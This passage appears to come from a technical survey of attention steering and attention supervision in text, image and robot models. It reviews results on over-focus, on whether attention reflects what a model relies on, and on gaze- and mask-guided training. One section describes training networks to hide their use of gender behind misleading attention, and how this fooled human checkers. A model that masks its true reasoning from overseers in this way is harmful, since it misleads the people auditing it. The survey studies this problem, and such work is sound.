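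SEKA has a similar drawback. Ge and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-4B's fluency on BiasBios from 4.64 to 3.68, while PRISM-Δ lowered it to 4.13. The text's coherence, rated from 1 to 5 by another language model, was 4.28 without steering, 3.15 with SEKA and 3.78 with PRISM-Δ.

Over-focus also appears when the instruction is to refuse certain topics. Venkateswaran and Contractor included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. A higher SpotLight target made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless question. SpotLight's usual target of 0.1 barely changed how many harmless questions the models answered.

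Guardieiro and colleagues compared these methods with InstABoost, their constant-bias method, on 15 tasks using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average success rate, from 0 to 1, for four groups of tasks.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no instruction | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
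| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

Steering helped most when the instruction was to express an emotion, such as sadness. On question answering, InstABoost did no better than the written instruction alone, and the other two methods did slightly worse. The differences in the last two columns are within the margins of error (0.07 and about 0.10), so there is no sign here that steering makes the model's answers more correct.

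Guardieiro and colleagues also had a language model rate answers for fluency and relevance, each from 0 to 2. In one example, the instruction was to sound sad and the user asked for a definition of art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the answer scored 2 for relevance. With a target of 0.4, the answer only described the model's sadness and scored 0. When InstABoost multiplied the instruction's exponentiated attention scores by 19, the answer still scored 2 for relevance, but its fluency was 1, compared with 2 at a multiplier of 3.

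SpotLight may make the model lose track of the question because, unlike InstABoost, it sharply raises attention to the highlighted text even in heads that normally attend to other parts of the prompt. This is an inference from the formulas, and none of these papers measured the effect in individual heads.

The ratings of Llama's answers are better evidence about side effects in ordinary use than the controlled test on logic puzzles. In that test, a small network's accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent at $B = 2.5$, a multiplier of about 12.

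### Is it enough to mark the text in the prompt?

Putting asterisks or tags around a passage takes almost no effort and works with models whose internals the user can't access. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared such marks with PASTA on three sets of questions about short texts. They tested four models (Llama-2-7B, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2). They emphasised either the question or the text with each method, and with marks they also emphasised both at once.

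| Emphasis | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 43.17 |
| asterisks | 43.66 |
| the word "emphasize" in tags | 48.68 |
| PASTA | 49.39 |

PASTA had the highest average, but it beat the best marks by less than a point and gave the best result in only 6 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt order. That count makes PASTA look worse than it was, because each combination compared twelve variants of marks (four kinds with three placements each) with only two of PASTA. If all fourteen variants were equally good, PASTA would come first in three or four of the 24 combinations.

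Both methods had unpredictable effects. With the question first, tags around the text raised GPT-J's accuracy on one dataset from 33.3 to 69.0 per cent, while asterisks lowered it to 26.9. On another dataset, with the text first, PASTA raised Llama-2's accuracy from 49.4 to 53.3 per cent and lowered GPT-J's from 46.2 to 41.7. The order of the prompt affected accuracy more than either method did. Without any emphasis, average accuracy was 36.44 per cent with the question first and 49.90 with the text first.

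We can't learn much from the experiment about distractions within a text, because Shaier and colleagues emphasised the whole text rather than the sentence with the answer. The CounterFact results are more informative about this, and they show that asterisks had far less effect than steering. The BiasBios results are less clear, since asterisks nearly matched or slightly beat SEKA on three of the five newer models. It seems sensible to try marks and a different prompt order first, and to steer if they fail.

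### Someone has to choose the span

All of these methods require knowing which text matters before the model answers. In BiasBios the important text is always the first sentence, and in HotpotQA the dataset supplies the relevant facts. An ordinary user with a long document often doesn't know where the answer is. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that choosing the tokens by hand doesn't scale to large experiments, and presents a method that selects them automatically as the model reasons.

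Ge and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on BiasBios, using three search programs to choose the span. The simplest, BM25, matches words.

| Span chosen by | Share of the right span covered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (no steering) | – | 79.80 |
| BM25 | 0.58 | 86.42 |
| Contriever | 0.68 | 89.14 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.76 | 90.86 |
| the dataset | 1.00 | 92.38 |

Even BM25 kept about half the benefit. In another experiment, replacing a fifth of the highlighted tokens with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy from 92.38 to 89.75 per cent. So steering tolerates some wrongly highlighted tokens, at least on this task.

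Neither experiment highlighted an entirely wrong span. The steering rules do not check whether the highlighted text is relevant, so they would amplify a misleading cue as readily as a good reason. If someone highlighted the exclamation mark in "awful film , truly !" by mistake, a bias of 2 would raise its attention weight from 0.50 to 0.88. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of highlighting unimportant or adversarial text to future work.

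More attention also doesn't guarantee more influence, because value vectors matter too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points this out for prompts in which a user's instruction conflicts with the system operator's. On BiasBios, however, attention mattered more than the values. Ge and colleagues got 92.38 per cent by editing only the keys, which help determine attention, 82.44 per cent by editing only the values, and 92.36 per cent by editing both.

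Steering doesn't change the network's parameters, so a network that has learned to rely on "!" will do so again on the next unmarked review. Steering is therefore better suited to an instruction that stays in a known place than to a cue that could appear in any new text.

### Steering compared with training

Attention supervision could in principle remove the habit itself, though the experiments with planted cues show that it often doesn't. A literature search found no experiment that compares it with direct stimulation on the same network with the same marks. The results for causal attention tuning and for SpotLight, for example, come from different tasks and mostly different models, so we can't compare the sizes of their gains.

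The nearest comparison concerns activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, rather than attention. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) steers the activations of Qwen3-1.7B either during reinforcement learning or only when the model answers. The table gives the model's average accuracy on mathematics problems, in per cent.

| Training | No steering when answering | Steering when answering |
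|---|---|---|
| none beyond the base model | 18.74 | 18.86 |
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.47 | 25.81 |
| reinforcement learning with steering | 30.34 | 30.85 |

Steering during training added almost 5 points, and most of that gain remained when the steering stopped. Steering only when the model answered added at most about half a point. But the steering was meant to make the model explore more varied solutions during training, and it used no marked inputs. The result shows that a network can keep what it learns under steering, which is a reason to try the same with attention, but it leaves open whether the network would learn to ignore a misleading cue.

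## Does a model rely on the inputs it has been taught to attend to?

Most networks attend more to the marked inputs after attention supervision, but they may not rely on them more when choosing a label. The best evidence so far comes from a sentiment classifier. Guiding only its top layer changed the attention there but had little effect on most other measures of which inputs the model relied on. Guiding every layer changed those measures too, but the model then classified less well.

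### How attention can move while the decision stays the same

Suppose a recurrent classifier that has learned to rely on the exclamation mark reads the review "awful film , truly !", and one number in each hidden state records the mark as 1 at "!" and 0 elsewhere. With attention weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, the corresponding number in the context vector is 0.50. Attention supervision then moves the weights to 0.5 on "awful" and 0.5 on "truly". If the hidden states stayed the same, that number would fall to 0, and the classifier could no longer use the mark.

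But training also changes the hidden states. A network that reads in both directions can pass the signal from "!" to the words before it. If the number rises to 0.5 at "awful" and at "truly", the context vector still contains $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. The attention matches its target, but the label depends on the exclamation mark just as much as before. The attention loss doesn't prevent this, and the task loss encourages it as long as the mark helps predict the label.

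A transformer also has the other routes already described: unguided heads and layers, residual connections and longer value vectors.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains the decisions of ordinary, unguided models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked the words of each text by attention and by a gradient measure, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 for a recurrent network that reads in both directions and about 0.65 for a simpler network that applies attention to each word's own vector, with no information from neighbouring words. On posts about hockey and baseball, tau was only about 0.1 for the recurrent network and again about 0.65 for the simpler one. This contrast is good evidence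 that attention becomes misleading when the hidden states mix information from different words.

They also froze trained recurrent networks and searched for very different attention weights that changed the output by at most 0.01. They often found weights almost as different from the original ones as possible. One network attended strongly to "waste" in a review that called a film "a waste of time". Other weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive. One exception was a network that detected diabetes from hospital records. Different weights did change its output, probably because a few words in the record reveal the diagnosis.

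Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search could choose new weights for each text separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some datasets, attention hardly mattered. On news articles, for example, a network scored an F1 of 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights on every word.

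Their strongest result comes from a test of whether attention picks out useful words. They took the attention weights of a trained LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. For comparison, they trained an adversarial LSTM to copy the ordinary LSTM's predictions while making its own attention as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores, with the adversarial LSTM's own scores in the last row.

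| Attention weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *the adversarial LSTM itself* | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights mostly worked poorly.

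But the last two rows also support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 with weights that gave the simple network 0.700, less than it scored with equal weights. The words the LSTM attended to were evidently weak predictors of the label on their own, so the hidden states at those positions must have carried information from elsewhere in the review. So a trained network can classify well while attending to the wrong words, not just a frozen one with altered attention weights.

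Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such networks exist for some tasks, and they warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision. They think the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for the inputs should use methods designed to produce them. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to end soon.

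Supervision trains a guided model's attention weights directly, so their agreement with the marks is not independent evidence that the model relies on the marked inputs. This would be true even if attention were a good guide to an ordinary network's decisions, so we don't have to settle that dispute for guided models.

### Training a network to look away from words it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how far attention and use can diverge. They chose tasks in which certain words were necessary for high accuracy, then penalised the network for attending to them. If these words have a total attention weight of $m$, the penalty is

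$$-\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a weight of 0.50 on "!" would cost 0.69, and a weight of 0.01 would cost 0.01.

In one task, the network had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender became a misleading cue. In another, the label was the person's gender and depended only on the pronouns. In a third, the researchers added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each short film review and penalised attention to the review itself. The table shows the results, in per cent, for an LSTM with $\lambda = 0.1$.

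| Task and penalised words | Accuracy without these words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on them | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon or physician (gender words) | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| gender (pronouns) | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| sentiment (the review) | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |

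In the first two tasks, attention to the penalised words almost disappeared, but accuracy didn't change. Without the pronouns, the network could identify gender only 63.3 per cent of the time. With the penalty, it was always right, so it must still have been using them. In the sentiment task, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, so the network was still using some information from the review.

A network can do this even without mixing. Pruthi and colleagues also tested a network that applies attention directly to word vectors. With $\lambda = 1$, its attention to the pronouns fell from 99.2 to 0.8 per cent, but its accuracy was still 99.2 per cent. They found that when information can't flow between words, networks tend to enlarge the vectors of the penalised words. The pronouns' vectors would have to be about 120 times as long to contribute as much as before.

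This workaround failed in the sentiment task. The same penalty lowered this network's attention to the review from 48.4 to 8.7 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 per cent, no better than guessing. The network had apparently stopped using the review. A penalty on attention may work better when the evidence is spread over many words and the network can't move it to other positions.

The penalty closely resembles losses that researchers use to guide attention. Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted it to penalize attention outside the marked inputs, so a guided network could use the same workarounds. But guidance has an advantage over these experiments: the marked inputs usually predict the label well, so a guided network needs the cue less.

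### Checking guided models with independent methods

Ferreira and colleagues tested directly whether guidance makes a model rely more on the marked words. They fine-tuned BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on 6,920 sentences from SST, with 15 random seeds per setting. A program produced the rationales using SST's sentiment labels for individual phrases.

They guided one of three measures at a time: the attention from [CLS] in the top layer, averaged over the heads; attention rollout, which combines attention across all the layers; or input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by how strongly the output responds to it.

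Rollout treats each layer's residual connection as if it were half of the attention. If $A^l$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, the combined weights are

$$R^l = (0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I)\,R^{l-1}$$

Suppose a model has two layers. In the lower layer, "awful" attends only to "!", and [CLS] attends only to itself. In the upper layer, [CLS] attends only to "awful", so its top-layer weights are 1 on "awful" and 0 on "!". Rollout assigns 0.5 to [CLS] and 0.25 each to "awful" and "!". Guiding rollout would therefore discourage the model from copying information from "!" into the position of "awful", while guiding the top layer would not.

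Ferreira and colleagues checked the trained models with two further methods, ALTI and DecompX, which the training never targeted. Both follow the words' contributions through all the layers and include the value vectors. DecompX also covers the small networks between the attention steps and, in one version, the classification layer. To compare the attribution methods, the researchers kept or removed the top-ranked words and measured the effect on the prediction. ALTI and DecompX did best, so they are probably a better guide than attention weights to what the model uses.

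The table gives each measure's agreement with the rationales as 100 times the AUC, so 50 is chance. DecompX includes the classification layer here. The last two columns give the F1 on SST's test sentences and the mean F1 on four other collections of reviews.

| Guided measure | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
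| none | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.36 | 90.1 |
| **Ordinary supervision** | | | | | | | |
| top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.33 | 91.0 |
| rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.09 | 90.9 |
| input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.13 | 90.4 |
| **Forced to a low explanation loss** | | | | | | | |
| top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 89.8 |
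| rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 88.1 |
| input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 82.0 |

Ordinary supervision of the top layer raised the agreement between its attention and the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but the agreement for DecompX attributions stayed at about 58. Ferreira and colleagues examined the layers separately and found that only the top layer's attention had moved towards the marked words. They conclude that the model satisfied the explanation loss in that layer while the lower layers kept using other words.

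ALTI is an exception, because its agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. The paper calls this effect small, but with 15 runs on each side and standard deviations below 3, it is unlikely to be chance. ALTI leaves out the small networks and the classification layer, so the increase may partly reflect the altered top-layer weights themselves. The model may also have come to rely slightly more on the marked words.

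Ordinary supervision of rollout barely changed even rollout itself, which went from 27.9 to 28.7. Its explanation loss stopped at 0.064, although a model trained on that loss alone reached 0.032. So they also trained models under a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{explanation}}(\theta) \le b$$

They set the bound $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they had reached without the task. With rollout, this changed all the measures. DecompX rose to 76.9 and ALTI to 87.9, so here the model probably did rely more on the marked words. But F1 fell from 94.36 to 91.11 on the test sentences, and also fell on the other reviews.

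When they forced the top layer's attention to match the rationales instead, agreement reached 87.6, but F1 on the test sentences barely changed. If the label had depended much on which words the top layer attended to, such a large change in attention should have affected F1. The rest of the model seems able to compensate easily for the change.

The scores on the other reviews suggest that guidance can help without changing what a model relies on. Ordinary supervision of rollout left the attributions almost unchanged, yet it raised the mean F1 by 0.8 points, nearly as much as the 0.9 from supervising top-layer attention. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly. Ferreira and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's agreement with the rationales and its F1 on unfamiliar reviews. This fits the suspicion, raised by the random-token control, that the extra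 loss often helps regardless of which words it targets.

The experiment doesn't show why forcing the model to use the marked words lowered its accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the model relied on those words too much. But the constraint on rollout also changes attention in every layer, which could damage what the model learned about language before fine-tuning. The rationales may also leave out words the model needs, such as those that connect one judgement with another.

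They used one model and one task, so the result may not generalise. They did repeat the comparison on 50 Yelp reviews, using rationales that a language model drafted and the researchers corrected. Ordinary supervision again raised the top layer's agreement, from 51.9 to 69.7, while agreement for DecompX hardly changed, from 59.5 to 59.1.

### Why SHAP barely changed when behaviour did

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran a similar check with SHAP, computing scores for 100 test texts per dataset (21 for the smallest) and measuring how often a marked token scored higher than an unmarked one (the AUC). When they trained BERT on all the SST sentences with the divergence as the attention loss, the AUC of its attention rose from 0.49 to 0.83, while the AUC of its SHAP scores fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

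This agrees with the DecompX results, but the results with Herrewijnen and colleagues' planted punctuation cue are harder to explain. When three quarters of the training reviews contained the cue, guidance with an absolute error made DeBERTa rely on it less, yet the AUC of SHAP rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. The researchers suggest that guidance changes the decision process only subtly, that SHAP can't detect such changes, or both.

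The way they summarised the SHAP scores may explain much of this. An average review has 456 unmarked tokens. Suppose 25 of them are punctuation marks containing the cue. The AUC compares every marked token with every unmarked one, so the cue is in only 25/456, or 5.5 per cent, of the comparisons. Even if guidance moved the cue from the top of the SHAP ranking to the bottom, the AUC would rise by only 0.055. DeBERTa still partly relied on the cue, so we should expect a smaller rise, and the AUC varied by up to 0.05 between runs.

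Repetition makes the cue even harder to detect. SHAP gives equal scores to tokens that contribute equally, so 25 interchangeable exclamation marks would split their combined score evenly. If together they contributed 0.50 to the prediction, each would score 0.02. A marked word that contributed 0.05 would rank above each of them, so the ranking could look sensible even when the punctuation, with ten times the word's influence, determined the label.

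BERT's results without guidance show that the AUC of SHAP is an insensitive measure. As the share of training reviews with the cue rose from a quarter to three quarters, BERT lost nearly all its ability to judge unaltered reviews, but the AUC fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. A more informative test would add up the SHAP scores of all the punctuation in a review and compare the totals before and after guidance.

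The measure probably missed a change in DeBERTa, since the flipped-cue test found one. For BERT, guidance seems to have failed, because the model still followed the punctuation almost every time. The objection about long texts applies less to Ferreira and colleagues' DecompX result, because SST sentences average only about 25 tokens.

SHAP's agreement with the marks did rise in one experiment, where Herrewijnen and colleagues trained DeBERTa on all the hate speech posts. The AUC for this agreement was 0.57 without guidance and between 0.68 and 0.75 with human marks. But it was between 0.65 and 0.74 with random marks, so most of the rise can't come from teaching the model which words matter. Across their experiments, SHAP agreed better with the marks when a model classified more accurately, whether or not its attention also agreed better with them.

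### Explanations that people prefer

Guided models can give explanations that people find better. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that classify film reviews by weighting their sentences. One learned the weights only from the reviews' labels. The other also learned from human rationales, weighting each sentence by the probability that a person would choose it as a reason. The first network classified 88.5 per cent of the test reviews correctly, and the second 90.0 per cent.

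Crowd workers were shown the three sentences that each network weighted most heavily in 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43 per cent of the reviews and the unsupervised network's for 20 per cent, and found them equally good for 36 per cent. In one negative review, the unsupervised network's top sentence described characters dealing drugs to raise money, while the supervised network's was a complaint that the jokes were obvious and fell flat.

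The workers judged which sentences better supported the label, so the experiment measured plausibility. The weights in these networks may also be fairly faithful, because each sentence has its own vector, which contains no information from the other sentences before the weighting. In BERT or an LSTM, equally convincing highlights would be weaker evidence of what the model relies on.

Plausible explanations are riskiest when the model is wrong. Strout and colleagues noticed that when both networks misclassified a review, the supervised one tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label. The other more often highlighted sentences that supported the right label, which could have alerted a reader to the mistake. Judging by their figures, this happened with only about nine reviews, so the pattern is worth following up but not yet established.

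Pruthi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that attention can mislead people. They showed participants the attention of occupation classifiers that relied heavily on gender but had learned to attend little to gender words. The participants came to believe that the classifiers did not use gender. An employer or regulator who checked a hiring model this way could make the same mistake and approve a model that relies on gender.

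Attention may not be useful to people even when it closely matches other importance measures. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees well with those measures. They tested whether attention-based explanations increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. But more trust is only desirable if the model deserves it. A guided model that still follows a misleading cue would be more dangerous if its attention highlights led people to stop checking its answers.

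## What happens when image models are told where to look?

An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a word. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels typically gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Researchers can mark where the model should look with a mask that traces an object's outline, a box around the object, or a record of where someone looked. To turn the mark into an attention target, they usually calculate how much of it falls in each patch and scale these amounts to sum to 1.

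Boxes are quick to draw, but they include some background. If a box around a bird covers 20 patches and the bird fills 12 of them, a target that spreads attention evenly over the box gives each patch 0.05 and puts 0.40 of the attention on the background. The background is often the misleading cue. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, recount how a network detected pneumonia very accurately on X-rays from one group of hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise a hospital's metal token in the corner of the scans.

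### Robots and vision-language models

Some of the newest work guides robots that act on camera images and written instructions. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a robot remotely through 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and pouring in the contents of a bowl. The operators watched one of the robot's three cameras at a time, on a screen with an eye tracker. Training then used their gaze as follows:

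1. For each gaze point, calculate where the same spot appears in the other two camera images. If this fails, use the centre of the image instead.
2. Blur the points into a heat map and divide it among the patches.
3. Add the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the attention that the instruction gives to the patches, in the last layer that combines language and vision.

The robot doesn't need gaze data once training is over. Across 18 real tasks, guidance raised the average success rate from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent. Targets from real gaze also worked better than generic ones, so the extra loss alone can't explain the gain. The operators were looking at what they needed for the task, unlike the readers whose eye movements had done little for sentiment classifiers. The success rates don't show whether the robot stopped relying on any particular misleading cue. *Sight* (2026) also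 guides where a robot attends in images, but gets its target regions from a separate network, so nobody has to record gaze for that step.

Vision-language models have a related problem: they often place very little attention on the image when generating an answer. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 to count how often two lines cross. They added a loss that pulled the last answer token's attention, in every layer, towards the image patches containing the crossings. Accuracy was 27.9 per cent for the original model, 49.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and at least 55 per cent with the attention loss added. This is modest evidence for the loss, because the test set has only about 240 pictures and the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is roughly 14 correct answers. They also report gains at tracing lines,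 pointing at objects and finding an object from its description.

Their loss doesn't directly address the problem they started from, because it rescales the attention on the image to sum to 1 before comparing it with the target. Suppose the image gets 0.10 of the attention, with 0.02 on the right patches. If training raises the 0.02 to 0.08, most of the image's attention is on the right patches, but text still gets 0.90 of the total.

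Other recent projects take their marks from existing annotations or software. *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) directs a small model's attention towards object masks from a segmentation program. *FOCUS* (2026) uses boxes to train a model to locate objects, then adds reinforcement learning because the attention loss doesn't ensure the model's own boxes are precise.

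### Turning classifiers away from the background

One image transformer labelled a bus as a snowplough because there was snow around it. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tried to correct such errors in seven trained models. They fine-tuned each on only 1,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with a mask for the object in each one. Instead of the attention weights themselves, they guided a relevance map that combines attention with gradients. The loss was

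$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{\text{background}} + 0.3L_{\text{object}}) + 0.2L_{\text{class}}$$

The first term pushes the relevance of the background towards 0. The second pushes the relevance of the object towards 1, but has a small weight because some parts of an object are more informative than others. The third makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts. Without the third term, the relevance maps matched the masks but accuracy fell sharply.

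The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The automatic masks came from another image transformer, which had learned without labels.

| Test images | Human masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that tend to fool classifiers | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet: objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
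| ImageNet-R: art, sculptures and other renditions | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| sketches | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The models gained most on photographs with unusual settings and least on sketches, which often have no background. This pattern suggests that they came to rely less on the background. Two older methods, which penalise gradients in the background, used the same human masks but helped less, so the masks alone don't explain the gains. For one model, ViT-B, the older methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.0 per cent to 17.5 and 18.9 per cent, while the new method raised it to 24.1 per cent.

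These results are better than those of Ferreira and colleagues, whose sentiment classifier lost accuracy even on unfamiliar reviews when they forced it to rely on the marked words. This may be because a mask contains nearly everything needed to name an object, whereas highlighted words often leave out context.

### How few marks, and how coarse?

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues tested how little annotation is enough to guide a model. They guided attributions rather than attention weights, mostly in convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Their preferred loss, the Energy loss, maximises the share of positive attribution inside the annotated box, which is the counterpart of penalising attention outside the marked regions.

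On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, training with boxes on only 25 images (1 per cent of the training set) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50 per cent made almost no difference with the Energy loss, but it clearly worsened results with a loss that required even attribution throughout the box.

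They also tested a misleading cue directly. In the Waterbirds-100 training set, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so the labels alone don't determine whether the bird or the background matters. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on land or water. They trained networks to name the kind of bird, using boxes on 1 per cent of the training images. In a second task, the networks had to name the background, so they guided them towards the area *outside* the box. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

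| | Naming the bird: waterbirds on land | Naming the bird: all images | Naming the background: waterbirds on land | Naming the background: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |

The same boxes improved either task, depending on whether the loss favoured the area inside or outside them. This is good evidence that the marked region matters and that the gain doesn't come merely from adding a loss. But the guided network was only 56.1 per cent accurate on waterbirds on land, slightly better than chance, so it must still have relied heavily on the background.

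### A recurrent network that takes glimpses

*Recurrent Networks for Guided Multi-Attention Classification* (Dai, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Guided Attention Recurrent Network (GARN) for tasks where the label depends on several small regions of a large image. In one task, the image contains two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. With few training images, a network can memorise where the digits were in each image instead of learning to read them, so their location becomes a misleading cue.

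GARN therefore divides the work between two recurrent networks that take a series of glimpses at the same places. One gets wider views and chooses where to look next, while the other gets only closer views and predicts the label. The first learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the glimpses are to the marked regions, which are needed only in the training images. This closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of blurred points.

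With 2,000 training images, GARN got more than 70 per cent of the sums right, while networks without marks did little better than guessing. Adding marks to a single recurrent network raised its accuracy by about 30 points. In another task, identifying the larger of the two digits, GARN was 6 points more accurate than the single network with marks. Both the marks and the division of work seem to help when data are scarce.

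These tests don't show whether GARN ignores the location. Its classifying network still receives the coordinates of each glimpse, and the digits in the test images lie around the same two points as in training. Moving the test digits elsewhere would test this directly.

### Radiologists' gaze

Ma and colleagues hid patches of medical scans based on radiologists' gaze, rather than adding a loss, to keep a model from relying on irrelevant areas. Their model, EG-ViT, keeps the 49 of 196 patches with the most gaze and sets the others to zero. A residual connection brings the original patches back just before the last layer so that the model doesn't lose the context entirely. Because the mask changes the input, the model would need a radiologist's gaze for every new scan to work as it did in training.

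On INbreast, a set of mammograms, EG-ViT classified 92.77 per cent of the test samples correctly (77 of about 83), compared with 83.13 per cent (69) for the same transformer without gaze. ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, reached 91.57 per cent without gaze, one sample fewer than EG-ViT. On chest X-rays, gaze raised the transformer's accuracy from 81.20 to 85.60 per cent, but its AUC fell slightly, from 74.46 to 74.10.

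The choice of patches affected accuracy. When Ma and colleagues kept only a single square of 49 patches around the point with the most gaze, accuracy on the mammograms fell to 79.52 per cent. With masks based on the model's own heat maps instead of gaze, it was 83.13 per cent. The radiologist's gaze therefore seems to have helped, although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few samples. A mask might also hint at the diagnosis, since a radiologist's gaze probably settles on a suspicious mass if there is one.

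The evidence that EG-ViT avoids misleading cues is weak. Ma and colleagues inspected heat maps for all 410 mammograms and judged that 264 had improved, 151 of them because the model no longer focused on the wrong area. But we would expect hiding the patches that radiologists ignored to change the heat maps in this way. Ma and colleagues didn't test the model on scans from another hospital, the kind of test that exposed the metal token.

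### Questions about images: do the right regions matter?

A model that answers questions about images can also rely on the wording of the question. If most bananas in the training set are yellow, it can answer "yellow" without using the image. In the dataset VQA-CP, the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so relying on the wording lowers the test score. The methods HINT and SCR raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both train the model's gradients, rather than its attention weights, to favour regions that people consider relevant.

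In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions, which is the image counterpart of the random-token control. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The ordinary test has the same common answers as the training data.

| Regions the loss favoured | HINT: changed answers | SCR: changed answers | HINT: ordinary test | SCR: ordinary test |
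|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (no guidance) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| random, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

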